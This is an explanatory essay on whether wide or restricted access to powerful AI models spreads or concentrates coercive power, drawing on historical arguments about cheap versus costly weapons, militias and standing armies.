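# Wide or restricted access to powerful AI models and the concentration of coercive power

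## What is being compared, and who could hold the power

Powerful AI models are dual-use, meaning that the abilities used for peaceful work, such as finding flaws in software or sorting large volumes of messages, can also be used for attack and repression. Governments, companies and researchers disagree about who should have access to these models. Some argue that wide access keeps any one government, company or faction from dominating the rest. Others argue that it arms attackers, strengthens repressive states or provokes harsher central control. The disagreement resembles a much older one about who should bear arms. Some writers trusted distributed force, the capacity for violence spread among many ordinary people, as in a citizen militia, while others preferred professional force, that of a paid and trained body such as a standing army.

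Both disputes concern coercive capacity, the ability to make others comply by force or the threat of it. Weapons, soldiers, policing, surveillance and cyberattack all contribute to it. Surveillance is included because a threat works only against people the threatener can find.

Concentration means how large a share of coercive capacity the strongest actor or small group holds, and how few others could block its use. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), which traces downloads of open AI models, uses two standard economic measures of how shares are distributed. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index adds up the squares of all the shares, and the Gini coefficient runs from 0 when everyone holds the same amount towards 1 when one actor holds everything. Four actors with a quarter each give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of 0.25. If one holds 70 per cent and the other three 10 per cent each, the index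 rises to 0.52. Coercive capacity cannot be measured this exactly, because a battalion, a network of cameras and a flaw in a rival's software have no common unit. Shares also do not reflect the ability of others to block the use of force, as when a ruler has less power than the size of the army suggests because officers may refuse an order.

The concentration of coercive power is different from how much harm the weakest actor can do, though people often conflate the two in this debate. A model that lets a lone attacker shut down a hospital's computers increases that harm but barely changes the army's share of force. A secret model inside one ministry may increase that ministry's share of force without increasing the harm a lone attacker can do.

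### Four relations of power

The answer also depends on which groups are being compared. A state's power over its citizens depends on whether its police and soldiers can compel a population that resists. Within a state, an army, a security service or a ruling circle may gain the means to overpower rival factions. A company may control a model that a government depends on, or the government may take control of the company. States also compete with one another. CSET, a Georgetown University centre that studies security and technology, considered such differences when it surveyed the effects of open models: a release may loosen a few large firms' hold on the industry, but it also gives the model to hostile states.

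A policy can therefore spread power in one relation and concentrate it in another. Suppose a leading laboratory publishes its code and algorithms. Nick Bostrom's paper *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) argues that unequal access to data and computing power would then explain most of the remaining differences between developers. The laboratory loses its lead, so power spreads among companies. But computing power follows existing wealth, and governments can control it to some extent, so a state with large data centres may gain power relative to citizens who have none. The paper also describes a case in which openness instead helps a small group get ahead. If hardware is already plentiful and only one idea is missing, a group with that idea can combine it with the published work and overtake everyone.

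### From the laboratory to the download

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training is the expensive part, and for GPT-4 it cost OpenAI around $100 million, according to *Competition, Innovation, and Research*, part of a 2024 report by NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency. Anyone with a copy of the weights can use the model without paying to train it, but running it still takes compute, the chips and data centres on which AI depends.

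The main constraint is memory, since the weights must fit into the memory of specialised chips. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion weights. At its original precision of two bytes per weight, the model fills 810 gigabytes. An Nvidia H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so the model needs 11 chips, or 12 to handle the longest text it accepts. A version compressed to one byte per weight needs at least eight. At early-2025 prices of about $25,000 a chip, the chips alone cost between $200,000 and $300,000. Full fine-tuning, which is further training that adjusts all the weights to a new purpose, takes 3.25 terabytes of memory. By contrast, a model with 8 billion weights that the Chinese company DeepSeek derived from a larger system runs on a personal computer. Solaiman and colleagues therefore distinguish release,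 which makes a model available, from access, which also takes money, hardware and skill.

Developers can choose among several access arrangements. In the most closed one, the model stays inside the laboratory, and the developer alone decides who uses it, sees what they do and can stop them. Outsiders, including the government, learn what the developer tells them or what the law forces it to disclose.

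A developer can also give access to selected partners, such as a few companies or a government agency, and a government may insist on choosing them. If the partners use the model through the developer's servers, the developer can still monitor their use and cut them off. If a partner receives the weights and runs them on its own machines, the developer can't monitor that use and has to rely on a contract or a court to withdraw access. Restricted access covers both sharing with selected partners and fully internal use.

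With public hosted access, anyone who accepts the provider's terms can use the model through a website or connect their software to it through an application programming interface (API). The weights stay on the provider's servers. The provider can check identities, limit requests, block a user at any time and change the model without notice. A government has indirect control because it can give the provider orders. The provider's control has drawbacks for users, whose private data passes through its servers. NTIA adds that a provider may cut off a start-up that threatens to compete with it.

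With open weights, anyone can download the model, run it and modify it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, notes that the developer can then no longer control access, monitor use or roll back the release. A developer that keeps a model closed can still release its weights later. Users can also train away an open model's safeguards and share the altered copy with many others. Licences offer little protection. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Chinese military projects used Meta's models although the licence forbade it.

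Cloud companies keep some control over a model after its open release, because a user who rents machines needs an account that the company can refuse or close. Only someone who owns enough hardware avoids that check, and Tse and colleagues conclude that misuse of the largest open models is for now mainly a risk from well-resourced actors. Withholding a model does not guarantee that its abilities stay out of reach, since a determined actor may steal the weights, use a rival's model or develop the capability independently.

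### The two positions as their authors first put them

OpenAI's founders argued for wide distribution when they launched the organisation as a non-profit in December 2015. Their launch statement called for AI to be an extension of individual human wills, "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible" (OpenAI, 2015). *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), posted the same day for the Future of Life Institute, reproduces the statement with "as is possible safely" in place of "as possible". The journalist Steven Levy asked the two co-chairs, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, whether they would also be empowering a "Dr. Evil". In an answer reprinted in Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), Altman said that most people are good and together contain the bad ones, and that many AIs would restrain an occasional bad actor in the same way. He said that nothing could counteract a single AI far stronger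 than everything else if it went wrong or fell into the wrong hands.

In 2024, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, applied the argument to companies, saying that open source would ensure "that power isn't concentrated in the hands of a small number of companies" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). He left open the possibility that he would stop releasing models, and he returned to the theme in August 2026 during a new dispute over open weights (Fortune, 2026).

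The case for wide access requires defenders to outnumber attackers and have tools of similar quality, but it does not require everyone to be well-meaning. Under restricted access, everyone's safety depends on the good conduct of whoever holds the model and of anyone who may later buy, inherit or seize control of it. Releasing a model for download also commits the provider to continued access, because the release cannot be revoked. Users keep a downloaded copy, but they can lose a hosted model when they most need it, for instance in a conflict with the provider or with the government that commands the provider. A 2024 essay published by Chatham House, a London policy institute, argued that centralised control is itself a risk, that discussions of AI safety often leave it out, and that only wider access to the technology can reduce it.

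The argument that openness has strategic drawbacks also dates from 2015. Within a week of OpenAI's launch, Slate Star Codex objected that publishing everything lets the most careless developer set the pace, because someone will always use a design before anyone has tested it. Bostrom then set out the argument in full in a paper about publishing code and science, not weights. He grants that more openness would probably do net good in the near term and would make a small group less likely to capture the future. He worries about the final stage of a race to very advanced AI, when the leader's margin shrinks if all competitors know the same methods. Suppose that making a system safe takes six months after it first works, or makes it run a hundred times slower. A developer with a long lead can accept that, but one with rivals close behind may lose the lead by trying. The more competitors there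 are, the more likely it is that one of them goes ahead without the safeguards.

Bostrom's other main argument depends on the offence-defence balance, meaning the resources an attacker needs to succeed compared with those a defender needs to stop the attack. If a technology makes destruction easy and protection very difficult, as an engineered microbe might, safety depends on every holder's restraint. To illustrate with figures that are not in the paper, if each holder independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing the disaster, the probability of avoiding it is 99 per cent with ten holders and about 37 per cent with a thousand. The majority's good intentions do not help if they have no defence. Bostrom also doubted that many AIs would keep one another in check, since systems built from the same published code may share a flaw.

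So the positions differ on two questions of fact. The first is whether many defenders with good tools can stop a few attackers with the same tools. The second is whether the leader would use a lead to be more careful or to take control.

OpenAI has acted on both positions. Its co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote in an email that as AI came closer "it will make sense to start being less open", because an unscrupulous actor with enormous hardware could misuse what the organisation published (reproduced in Willison, 2024). Chatham House notes that by 2023 the company was describing its original thinking about openness as wrong. In August 2025 it nevertheless released two open-weight models, its first since GPT-2. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) quotes the company as saying it wanted to extend "democratic AI rails" built in the United States. The company was now speaking of rivalry between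 states, whereas its founders had spoken in 2015 of individuals and a single dominant entity.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

Comparative history can show whether societies that relied on militias, or on costly weapons, tended to have particular forms of government. But it is hard to separate the effect of a weapon from the effect of whatever led a society to adopt it. The analogy with AI is also loose because, unlike a powerful AI model, a rifle costs nearly as much to copy as to make the first time and can be used without a data centre. Formal models avoid the difficulty of separating causes in the historical record by stating their assumptions and deriving what follows. They can show which assumption drives a conclusion, but other methods are needed to test whether that assumption holds in the world.

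Figures on downloads, prices and chips show who could run a given model. *Economies of Open Intelligence* treats downloads as the closest available proxy for adoption, but adoption alone does not give anyone the power to make others comply. Controlled trials measure something closer to harm. Researchers give a model to some participants but not others, then compare how well the two groups perform a task. The difference shows how much that model helped those participants. Such a trial cannot show how many people would attempt the task in the real world. It also cannot show how the model affects the offence-defence balance unless the researchers test defenders too.

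Incident reports and field observation record actual use, but how people access a model affects which incidents become known. The provider of a hosted model can detect misuse and publish what it finds, while the developer of an open-weight model usually cannot, so counts of known incidents may make open-weight models look safer than they are. Özcan and colleagues similarly warn that the absence of a catastrophe so far is no evidence of safety. The restrictions of 2026 show what companies and governments did when they had the power to refuse access. That record covers only a few months, and nobody can observe what would have happened if they had released the same models.

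## The argument that cheap weapons spread power and costly ones concentrate it

The best-known version of this argument is George Orwell's essay *You and the Atom Bomb*, published in October 1945, two months after the United States dropped atomic bombs on Japan. Orwell wrote that the most urgent question about the bomb was how difficult it was to manufacture. He proposed a general rule, with exceptions, that government tends towards despotism when the dominant weapon is expensive or hard to make, and that ordinary people have a chance when it is cheap and simple. He therefore called tanks, battleships and bombers tyrannical weapons, and muskets, rifles, longbows and hand grenades democratic ones.

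Orwell argued that a simple weapon helps the weak only "so long as there is no answer to it". A rifle helps a rebel far more against soldiers who carry the same rifle than against a government with tanks and aircraft, so the price of a weapon matters only in relation to the other side's weapons.

Orwell thought muskets and rifles were cheap and simple enough to spread power. Workshops almost anywhere could make a flintlock musket, which helped the American and French revolutions succeed. The breech-loading rifle was more complicated, but scores of countries could produce it and smugglers could move it easily, so Boers, Moroccans and even Tibetans could fight for their independence. Orwell wrote that every later advance in weapons favoured the state over the individual and industrial countries over poor ones. By his count, five states could wage war on a grand scale in 1939, and only three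 in 1945. An atomic bomb that only three or four countries could build would continue the trend. He thought a bomb as cheap as a bicycle might have ended the centralised police state, but it might also have let one person do catastrophic harm and plunged the world back into barbarism.

Carroll Quigley, a historian at Georgetown University, turned the rule into a theory with measurable terms in *Introduction to Weapons Systems and Political Stability* (1983), which his colleagues published after his death. He called a weapon "amateur" if an ordinary man could buy it with no more than a year's savings and learn to use it well in weeks or months. "Specialist" weapons cost more and take longer to master. He placed the high point of amateur weapons around 1880, when an American could buy a Winchester rifle or a Colt revolver for little more than a hundred dollars and, he claimed, no government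 could get anything better. He argued that in such conditions a minority cannot easily force the majority to obey, and political equality and majority rule tend to appear. Around 1100, Europe's supreme weapons were the knight and the castle, which fewer than one man in a hundred could afford.

Harry Hogan's foreword to the book applied the scheme to the last thousand years, in a table that the blog Isegoria reproduces:

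| Dates | Dominant forces | Form of government |
|---|---|---|
| 970 to 1200 | Mounted knights and castles | Feudalism |
| 1200 to 1520 | Hired men-at-arms and archers | Feudal monarchy |
| 1520 to 1800 | Hired troops with muskets, pikes and cannon | Dynastic monarchy |
| 1800 to 1935 | Mass armies of citizens | Democracy |
| From 1935 | Specialist armies | Managerial bureaucracy |

The sociologist Stanislav Andreski had approached the question through the size of armies in *Military Organization and Society* (1954). He held that military organisation shapes a society mainly by determining who can use violence, according to *Stanislav Andreski* (2005), a summary on the History News Network. In his view, those who control armed force almost always form the top stratum, whether they command the troops or pay for them. He claimed that inequality falls with a rise in the military participation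 ratio, the share of a population that bears arms. Quigley's estimate that early medieval Europe needed more than a hundred peasants to support each mounted fighter implies a ratio below one per cent.

Andreski's ratio and Quigley's prices often change together, but not always. An expensive weapon that needs a large crew can raise the share of people under arms, and a cheap weapon leaves that share low if the ruler keeps a small army. Andreski thought that in his own time, better transport and the growing superiority of organised forces over unarmed people made it fairly easy to keep down the population of the whole world. He doubted that even the United States would stay liberal if it came to dominate.

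### From the price of a weapon to a constitution

According to this argument, the cost of the best weapons and the training they require determine how many people can fight effectively. Much of the population can if a farmer can afford the weapon and learn to use it in a few weeks, but few can if it takes the income of a manor and a childhood of practice. A ruler needs the consent of those who can fight, and they obtain institutions that protect their interests, such as an assembly, a wider vote or legal rights.

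Ben Landau-Taylor's *Why the Bureaucrats Won't Be Toppled* (2025), an UnHerd essay, applies a version of Quigley's theory in which rulers may need consent because armed people can revolt. In his account, groups that could win a fight rarely start one. They bargain and test what they can get away with over decades, and an occasional war or uprising abroad shows everyone how strong each side is. He points out that by the 1830s voters chose the members of the Electoral College in every American state except South Carolina, although the founders had meant it to be a body of wise elites.

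Rulers may also need consent because they need recruits. Bradley Craycraft, a US Army strategist, writes in *Algorithmic Giants, Ethical Infants* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) that once massed infantry could beat knights, kings had to bring common people into their wars, and offered them rights and a share in national life in return. This bargain can work even if the state owns every gun, as long as it has no substitute for its own people. What people receive for serving also varies. Yagil Levy, a scholar of civil-military relations, calls a group's ability to turn military service into rights and other rewards in civilian life "convertibility," and he treats the participation ratio as only one of five variables that affect it.

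Under these two mechanisms, a cheap new weapon makes revolt easier if anyone can own it, but one that works without a soldier lets a ruler stop recruiting, which removes a reason to bargain with the population.

### Muskets in the service of kings

Gunpowder is the hardest case for the theory. In Hogan's table, mercenaries with muskets coexisted with dynastic monarchy for 280 years. A reader of a 2026 essay on the subject made the same objection, writing that longbows, pikes and early guns were challenging mounted knights from about 1200 and had convincingly beaten them by about 1500, "so then where was the democracy?"

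Quigley answered that guns remained expensive and difficult to use for more than four hundred years after 1350, so he classed them as specialist weapons. In his account, only the cheap handguns and mass production of the nineteenth century made men equal in power. He argued that southern and eastern Europe lacked democracy because living standards there rose too slowly for people to afford guns before machine guns and rapid-firing artillery arrived.

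This answer conflicts with other accounts of the same weapon. Orwell praised the eighteenth-century musket because it was simple to make. In *The future of war is the future of society*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2025) imagines a poor farmer who needs two weeks of training to shoot a nobleman off his horse. That would make the gun easy to use by Quigley's definition. Quigley gives a price for the guns of 1880 but none for a musket of 1600 or 1750. Without one, a historian can call a weapon amateur or specialist after seeing which government followed. His claim about 1880 is also too strong, because he describes nineteenth-century battles as opening with an artillery barrage, and households did not own artillery.

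A better explanation may be that an army of musketeers was expensive even though each musket was cheap. Smith notes that firearms were common by the 1400s, but armies grew from tens of thousands of men to hundreds of thousands only in the 1600s. Armies that large required loans and efficient tax collection. Smith cites the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that the surviving regimes were those that built bureaucracies to raise the money. Cheap muskets therefore strengthened whoever could pay for the largest number of them. Mercenaries served whoever paid them, so their employers did not need to give the population a vote.

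Artillery also weakened the nobles. A castle was among the most expensive weapons of its time, yet Quigley says that castles divided power in Europe among small, almost private territories. A lord with a castle could refuse an order and sustain the refusal, which is how Quigley defines defensive superiority. Power was therefore spread widely among lords, while peasants had almost none. By 1580 guns had made the private castle obsolete, and kings, who could best afford siege guns, gained power over the nobles. Castles and cannon were both costly, but castles strengthened nobles against kings because they favoured defence, while cannon strengthened kings against nobles because they favoured attack. Andreski likewise expected power to concentrate when attack is stronger and to disperse when defence is.

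The same invention could have different effects in different places. According to a reader's comment under Smith's essay, the historian Tonio Andrade argues that crude cannon could knock down the thin stone walls of many European castles but not China's city walls, which were made of pounded earth five to ten metres thick. In Orwell's terms, these walls were an answer to the cannon, and China had them before cannon arrived.

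### Farmers and rowers in ancient Greece

A rival theory attributes democracy to a class of fighters who were trained, owned property and could organise. A commenter on *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* (2026), an essay discussed below, argues that untrained peasants have little bargaining power because they are easily replaced. A large class of skilled fighters has more, according to the commenter, because it is too numerous for a ruler to buy off individually and has enough money and education to press its demands.

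The main example is the hoplite, a Greek infantryman who fought with a spear and large round shield in a dense formation called the phalanx. Aristotle connected the growing strength of infantry with the spread of political rights. Modern historians developed this into the idea of a "hoplite revolution", in which free farmers who could afford the equipment joined the army and later gained a role in government. The case fits both theories. Quigley regards hoplite arms as amateur weapons, because iron had become cheaper and incomes had risen by about 600 BC. Under the rival theory, the important fact is that hoplites were landowners who bought their own equipment.

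Some poor Athenians supported the phalanx as lightly armed skirmishers but had little political influence, according to Raaflaub in *Archaic and Classical Greece*. Their weapons must have been cheaper than a full set of armour, so cheap arms did not bring them influence while heavy infantry decided battles. This fits Orwell's wording, which concerns the dominant weapon, and counts against any claim that cheap weapons are enough by themselves to spread power.

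Athens extended political power further in the fifth century BC, when it became a naval empire. Its main warship, the trireme, needed a large crew of skilled rowers, who generally came from the middle and lower classes. No rower could have bought a trireme, and Raaflaub describes the new naval warfare as permanent and professional, so the trireme was a specialist weapon by Quigley's definitions. Yet Athens had full democracy among its citizens. Andreski's ratio accounts for this better, since the city needed thousands of poor men to row. Citizens, however, made up only about 10 to 20 per cent of the residents. Sparta used the same infantry equipment as its neighbours to hold down a large enslaved population, whose farm work supported a professional army of citizens.

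Raaflaub also doubts that military change came first. The *Iliad* already describes fighting in masses, and the hoplite shield, found in tombs from about 725 BC, has a grip and shape that make sense only in a dense formation. Communities had therefore fought together before they had the special equipment. He proposes that the city-state, land ownership and the phalanx developed together, each affecting the others. If so, a society of fairly equal farmers may have chosen a weapon that suited it, which then helped preserve that equality.

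Interpretive history of this kind can suggest how a weapon might affect a government and can reveal exceptions to a simple rule. Mercenaries with muskets show that portable firearms alone do not produce popular government, and triremes show that popular government can grow around an expensive weapon. This method is much weaker at establishing how far weapons explain the rise of democracy, because the historian selects the cases and decides which weapon was dominant. Quigley's table also allows the delay between a change of weapons and a change of government to range from 500 years in the Bronze Age to 17 in the twentieth century. He attributes the shortening to faster communications, but a theory with such flexible timing can fit many possible histories.

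Other causes fit the same dates, and *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* mentions two. Democracies can raise more tax because people pay more willingly for a state they consider theirs, and elections let a movement that could win a civil war take office without fighting one. To separate these causes, researchers need to compare countries, as later work on the longbow and on mass armies does.

### Language models as tanks or muskets

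When ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union immediately thought of Orwell's tank, because only a few giant companies had the money, data and expertise to build such a system. By August 2025 he was less certain, as he explained in *Many Are Focused on the Wrong Questions When it Comes to AI* (Stanley, 2025). More developers could build models, open models had a plausible path to the top tier, and compression let people do useful work on their own machines. He proposed watching whether training still requires an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project, whether people can run the models they want on local hardware, and whether open research stays healthy.

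A model that runs on a personal computer passes Quigley's test of a year's savings, but Llama 3.1 405B, which needs at least $200,000 worth of chips, fails. Passing is not enough to meet Orwell's condition. If a government or company has a much stronger model, the one on a citizen's computer may be closer to the skirmisher's javelin than to the hoplite's spear.

Stanley is concerned mainly with power over information. If a handful of companies control the models that everyone uses, they can filter what people learn, monitor their questions and refuse to serve them, just as card companies have refused to serve journalists whom officials disliked. Models that people run themselves would remove much of that control, as the printing press broke the medieval church's near-monopoly on publishing. Only part of the power Stanley describes is coercive, though, and a private model that protects its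 user from a provider's surveillance doesn't give that person any means of resisting a police force.

He also denies that a technology's natural tendency determines its political effects. Soviet dissidents used photocopiers to spread forbidden texts, but manufacturers can add hidden marks that link a page to the machine that printed it. Broadcast television suits a dictator, but free-speech rules, independent control and competition can limit the danger. The same AI model could therefore have different political effects under different laws.

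### Drones and the need for consent

Writers who apply the theory to AI weapons disagree even more sharply. The New Atlantis' *A Shakeup Is Coming for the Nation-State* suggests that AI and drones may shift power away from whoever holds territory. *LLM-Powered Drones Could Reverse the "Democratization of Warfare"*, from a Carnegie AI safety newsletter, accepts that cheap drones now help outgunned forces but argues that more capable AI could return the advantage to the superpowers.

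Smith predicted in 2013 that autonomous drones would one day be cheaper than infantry at any scale and would end what he called the Age of the Gun. He expects drones to be undemocratic weapons, at least in economic terms, because wars between drone forces would depend on factories, supply chains and knowledge of AI. Orwell's rule might suggest the opposite, since a single drone costs little. Smith is mainly concerned with competition between states. He warns that a country that fails to reorganise around the new weapons risks conquest, and he thinks China is adapting fastest. He also raises the possibility that only centralised control of thought can hold a nation together in the age of social media, though he hopes other methods exist.

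Landau-Taylor also doubts that drones will restore popular power, since states can draw on industrial production and could probably trace the attackers. He claims no popular revolt since the Second World War has fought pitched battles against even a third-rate army. This overstates the case, because the Viet Minh, with Chinese help, defeated the French army at Dien Bien Phu in 1954. He says the revolutions of 1989 to 1991 succeeded because governments lacked the will to crush them. If he is right, the obedience of soldiers and officials matters as much as the price of their weapons.

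Autonomous weapons could remove this check. Craycraft thinks that armies need large numbers of cheap machines to survive a modern war, but that using them ends the bargain between rulers and recruits. Politicians could wage war without asking families to accept casualties, and voters would lose an important reason to restrain them. Cheap weapons would then concentrate power, because they would replace the people whose service gave them influence.

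*Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* extends this argument to control at home. Its author accepts that expensive weapons have not so far made democracy obsolete, because only states with broad public support could pay for enough of them. That may change if automated industry supplies the revenue and machines do the fighting. Robots may carry out orders that human soldiers would refuse, and surveillance may make it cheap to find and kill dissenters. The author expects that a state might then ignore mass protests, while individual hackers or saboteurs could still disrupt large systems. The strongest actor would then hold a large share of coercive power, and a lone attacker could also do great harm.

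A commenter replied that winning a war is easier than governing afterwards. An occupying force can draw little wealth from a modern economy unless it persuades people that its rule is legitimate. The same applies to a government facing revolt at home, since insurgents can deny it the use of mines, factories and roads. The commenter thought robots were no better than riflemen at persuading people to cooperate. Another reader objected that some wars have narrower aims, such as destroying an enemy's air defences, and require no occupation.

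A distinction in Quigley's introduction supports the reply. Missile weapons, from arrows to rockets, mainly kill, whereas weapons such as a baton let the user apply more or less force until someone obeys. If a prisoner refuses to get into a vehicle, a policeman can push him in, but he can't use a grenade to do it. An armed drone has the same limitation, though a robot that can seize and hold people would not.

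Defenders of the essay answered that a ruler with enough machines may not need people's cooperation, because their labour no longer gives them leverage if robots dig the ore and build more robots. The commenter conceded that a ruler could kill or displace a hostile population to secure resources. The commenter's reply is therefore strongest where rulers still depend on people's work, and weakest where machines supply the state's income and rulers are prepared to kill or expel the inhabitants.

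## Citizen militias and professional forces: the older debate

A government can give an amateur weapon in Quigley's sense, such as a cheap rifle, to either a citizen militia or a paid army. Political writers have therefore argued for centuries about who should be armed, whatever the weapon. Supporters of militias feared that a separate body of soldiers would serve its own interests or those of whoever paid it. Supporters of professional forces replied that amateurs lose wars, and that a country with many independent armed groups has no peace.

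### Machiavelli and the mercenaries

Niccolò Machiavelli organised a militia for the Florentine republic and, after the republic had fallen, wrote *The Prince* around 1513, in which he called mercenaries "useless and dangerous". He argued that men who fight for a small wage will not die for their employer, so they rob him in peacetime and run away in war. An incompetent captain would lose, but hiring a better one would not help, because he would pursue his own power. The Milanese, for example, hired Francesco Sforza to fight Venice. He beat the Venetians in 1448, then allied himself with them against Milan and made himself duke of the city in 1450. Machiavelli thought troops borrowed from another ruler, known as auxiliaries, were no safer, because a ruler who lost with them was ruined and one who won became their captive.

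Machiavelli wanted states to arm their own people. He argued that a republic can send a citizen to command, recall him if he fails, and use the law to restrain him if he succeeds. He cited Rome, Sparta and the Swiss as peoples who were both armed and free, although Sparta's army held down a large enslaved population. He recruited his own militia from country people who had no share in governing Florence, rather than from its citizens. In 1512 Spanish troops stormed Prato, which the militia was defending, and the Florentine republic soon collapsed. *The Machiavellian Massacre*, a University of Edinburgh history post, describes the sack as a personal and political humiliation.

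Italian rulers had heard the warnings about mercenaries long before Machiavelli repeated them. Yet between the mid-thirteenth and mid-fifteenth centuries, nearly all the city-states replaced their citizen armies with hired foreigners. The economists Leeson and Piano argue in *The golden age of mercenaries* (2020) that citizens threatened rulers in a way that foreigners did not, because citizens knew how the city worked and cared who ran it. Florence's militia deposed the city's rulers in 1250, and Genoa's did the same in 1257. Mercenaries might desert or plunder the countryside, but they wanted money and usually moved on after a contract of two to six months.

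Leeson and Piano express the choice as a small model. Let *c* be the share of the army made up of citizens, *g* the share of citizens who support the ruler, and *v* the fraction of the ruler's wealth that an all-mercenary army would take. Hostile citizen soldiers depose the ruler with probability *c*(1 − *g*), and mercenaries take a fraction *v*(1 − *c*) of the wealth *w*. The ruler chooses *c* to maximise

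[1 − *c*(1 − *g*)] × *w*[1 − *v*(1 − *c*)].

If mercenaries would take half of everything, a ruler supported by at least two-thirds of the citizens does best with an all-citizen army. With support from half the citizens, the best army is half citizens, and with support from a quarter, it is one-sixth citizens.

Around 1200, Venice and Florence were both large, rich republics with citizen armies. Venice's rulers remained secure afterwards, while power in Florence repeatedly changed hands by force. In the 1320s Venice fought Verona with 3,300 soldiers, all of them citizens. Mercenaries made up 84 per cent of the 2,500 cavalry that Florence's war captain recruited in 1325, and 98 per cent of the 2,040 that the city sent against Pisa in 1341. Florentine governments seem to have used mercenaries to replace the troops they had most reason to fear. Nobles traditionally served as cavalry, and artisans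 and merchants as infantry. The guild-based government of 1260 hired only cavalry, while a rival faction with more support among the horsemen hired only infantry in 1302.

Some other explanations fit the dates poorly. The Black Death arrived a century after Florence began hiring mercenaries in large numbers, and Venice, which suffered just as badly, did not switch to them. But Leeson and Piano acknowledge that their evidence is only qualitative and comes from two cities, and their judgements of stability leave room for interpretation. For example, Venice used mercenaries in 1299, two years before the first plot that the study counts as unrest, so they link the hiring to a 1297 law that restricted membership of the Great Council. They also assume that mercenaries do not try to rule, but Sforza did.

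If the study is broadly right, hiring mercenaries was a sensible choice for insecure rulers, not the blunder Machiavelli took it for. It exposed the city to robbery but helped the ruler stay in power. The study supports his belief that armed citizens can restrain a government, though Italian militias often did so as the armed wing of a guild coalition. It weakens his advice that rulers arm their citizens, because only a popular ruler could safely do so. The rulers who most need a militia to restrain them are also the most likely to abolish it. Florence banned its people from owning swords in 1280.

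### Madison's half a million

In January 1788, during the campaign to ratify the US Constitution, James Madison answered the fear that the new federal government would raise an army and crush the states. In *The Federalist 46* he assumed an army as large as the country could support. He put the limit at one per cent of the population, or one in twenty-five of those able to bear arms, which gave 25,000 to 30,000 soldiers. Nearly half a million militiamen would oppose them, or about 17 to 20 for each soldier.

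Madison relied on the militia's organization as well as its numbers. Its officers would come from its own ranks, and state governments that people trusted would unite and direct it. A threat to one state would alarm the rest, and they would write to one another and agree on a plan. He was unsure whether Europeans could overthrow their kings with weapons alone, but sure that they could if they also had local governments and officers of their own. He considered the danger far-fetched anyway, because voters would have to keep electing traitors for years while supplying them with soldiers and money.

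Other essays in the same series were less confident about militias. According to *On Standing Armies and Militias*, a University of Louisville text, these essays argued that only a professional army can defeat another professional army, and that Americans could not have won independence with militias alone.

Citizens' numerical advantage over soldiers has grown since Madison's time. The legal scholar Rosa Brooks, in *Understanding Current Threats to Democracy* (2025), puts the active US military at about 1.3 million people, less than half of one per cent of the population. But Madison's militiamen carried much the same muskets as regular soldiers, whereas today's military has weapons that can counter the rifle, or an "answer" to it in Orwell's terms.

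### Smith and the division of labour

Adam Smith made the case for professional soldiers in Book V of *The Wealth of Nations* (1776). He wrote that every man among hunters and herders is a warrior because ordinary life prepares him for war. A farmer can fight between sowing and harvest, but a weaver loses income whenever he leaves the loom, even for an hour of drill. A commercial country's wealth attracts invaders, while its people are too busy working to train against them. Its government can create a militia by forcing citizens to drill, or a standing army by paying some of them to be full-time soldiers. Smith preferred a standing army because soldiers, like workers in any other trade, become more skilled when they specialise.

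Adam Smith thought obedience mattered even more than skill. Firearms had reduced the advantage of a strong or dexterous fighter, but their noise and smoke, and the danger of unseen shots, made it harder to keep troops in order. Men who answer to an officer once a week, and otherwise manage their own affairs, do not learn to obey instantly. Smith thought the best militias were those of peoples such as the Tartars, who followed the same chiefs in war as in peace.

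Smith claimed that all of history confirmed the superiority of standing armies over militias. Philip of Macedon's standing army conquered the Greek militias, and Hannibal's veterans beat Roman militias until long campaigning had turned the Romans into a standing army too. Smith expected the American militia to become a match for British regulars if the war lasted another campaign. His rule is hard to disprove, since a militia that starts winning can count as a standing army. But it implies that the advantage comes from constant practice under command, which part-time soldiers can get if a war lasts long enough.

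Smith accepted that a standing army could threaten liberty. Caesar's army destroyed the Roman republic, and Cromwell's drove out the English parliament. But he considered an army safe where the sovereign commands it and the leading nobles and gentry are its officers, because they hold most of the civil authority and have the most to lose from its overthrow. He thought such an army might even favour liberty, because a government that a small riot could topple has to punish every complaint, whereas one with a reliable army can ignore even wild protests.

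In the section on arms in his earlier lectures, Smith had said that a standing army generally takes the king's side, because the king appoints and pays the soldiers, and that a proper militia never would. The two positions are compatible, because officers from the ruling class have good reason to protect the constitution from an ambitious general but much less reason to protect the people it excludes.

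### One holder of force or many

Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan*, published in 1651 after the English civil wars, that people are roughly equal because even the weakest can kill the strongest, by a secret plot or with allies. In his view, without a common power over them, even peaceful people have reason to strike first, since they cannot be sure what their neighbours intend. He wanted everyone to accept a sovereign who would decide when to use force, though each person would keep the right to defend his own life. He opposed dividing the sovereign's powers because the holders might fight one another. He therefore accepted an extreme concentration of coercive power in return for protection from everyone else.

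In the early twentieth century, the sociologist Max Weber similarly defined the modern state as an organisation that successfully claims "the monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force" (quoted in Horwitz and Anderson, 2009, *Guns, Democracy, and the Insurrectionist Idea*). The monopoly covers the right to authorise force, so a state can let private people own weapons and defend themselves against a burglar without giving up its claim. A cruel government can meet this definition as well as a just one.

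In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993), the economist Mancur Olson explained why people might prefer even a selfish ruler to none. A roving bandit takes everything, because whatever he leaves will go to the next gang, so people have little reason to produce. A bandit who settles down and controls one territory gains by taking a regular share and protecting his subjects from other thieves. If he takes a third of all income, he receives a third of any increase, so he will pay for a road or a police patrol as long as each coin he spends raises total income by at least three.

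Olson thought a democratic majority would tax less than an autocrat, because its members earn their living in the economy they tax. An autocrat who expects to lose power soon has the same reason as a roving bandit to take everything. Olson's argument also assumes that the ruler needs people's work, and automation could reduce that need.

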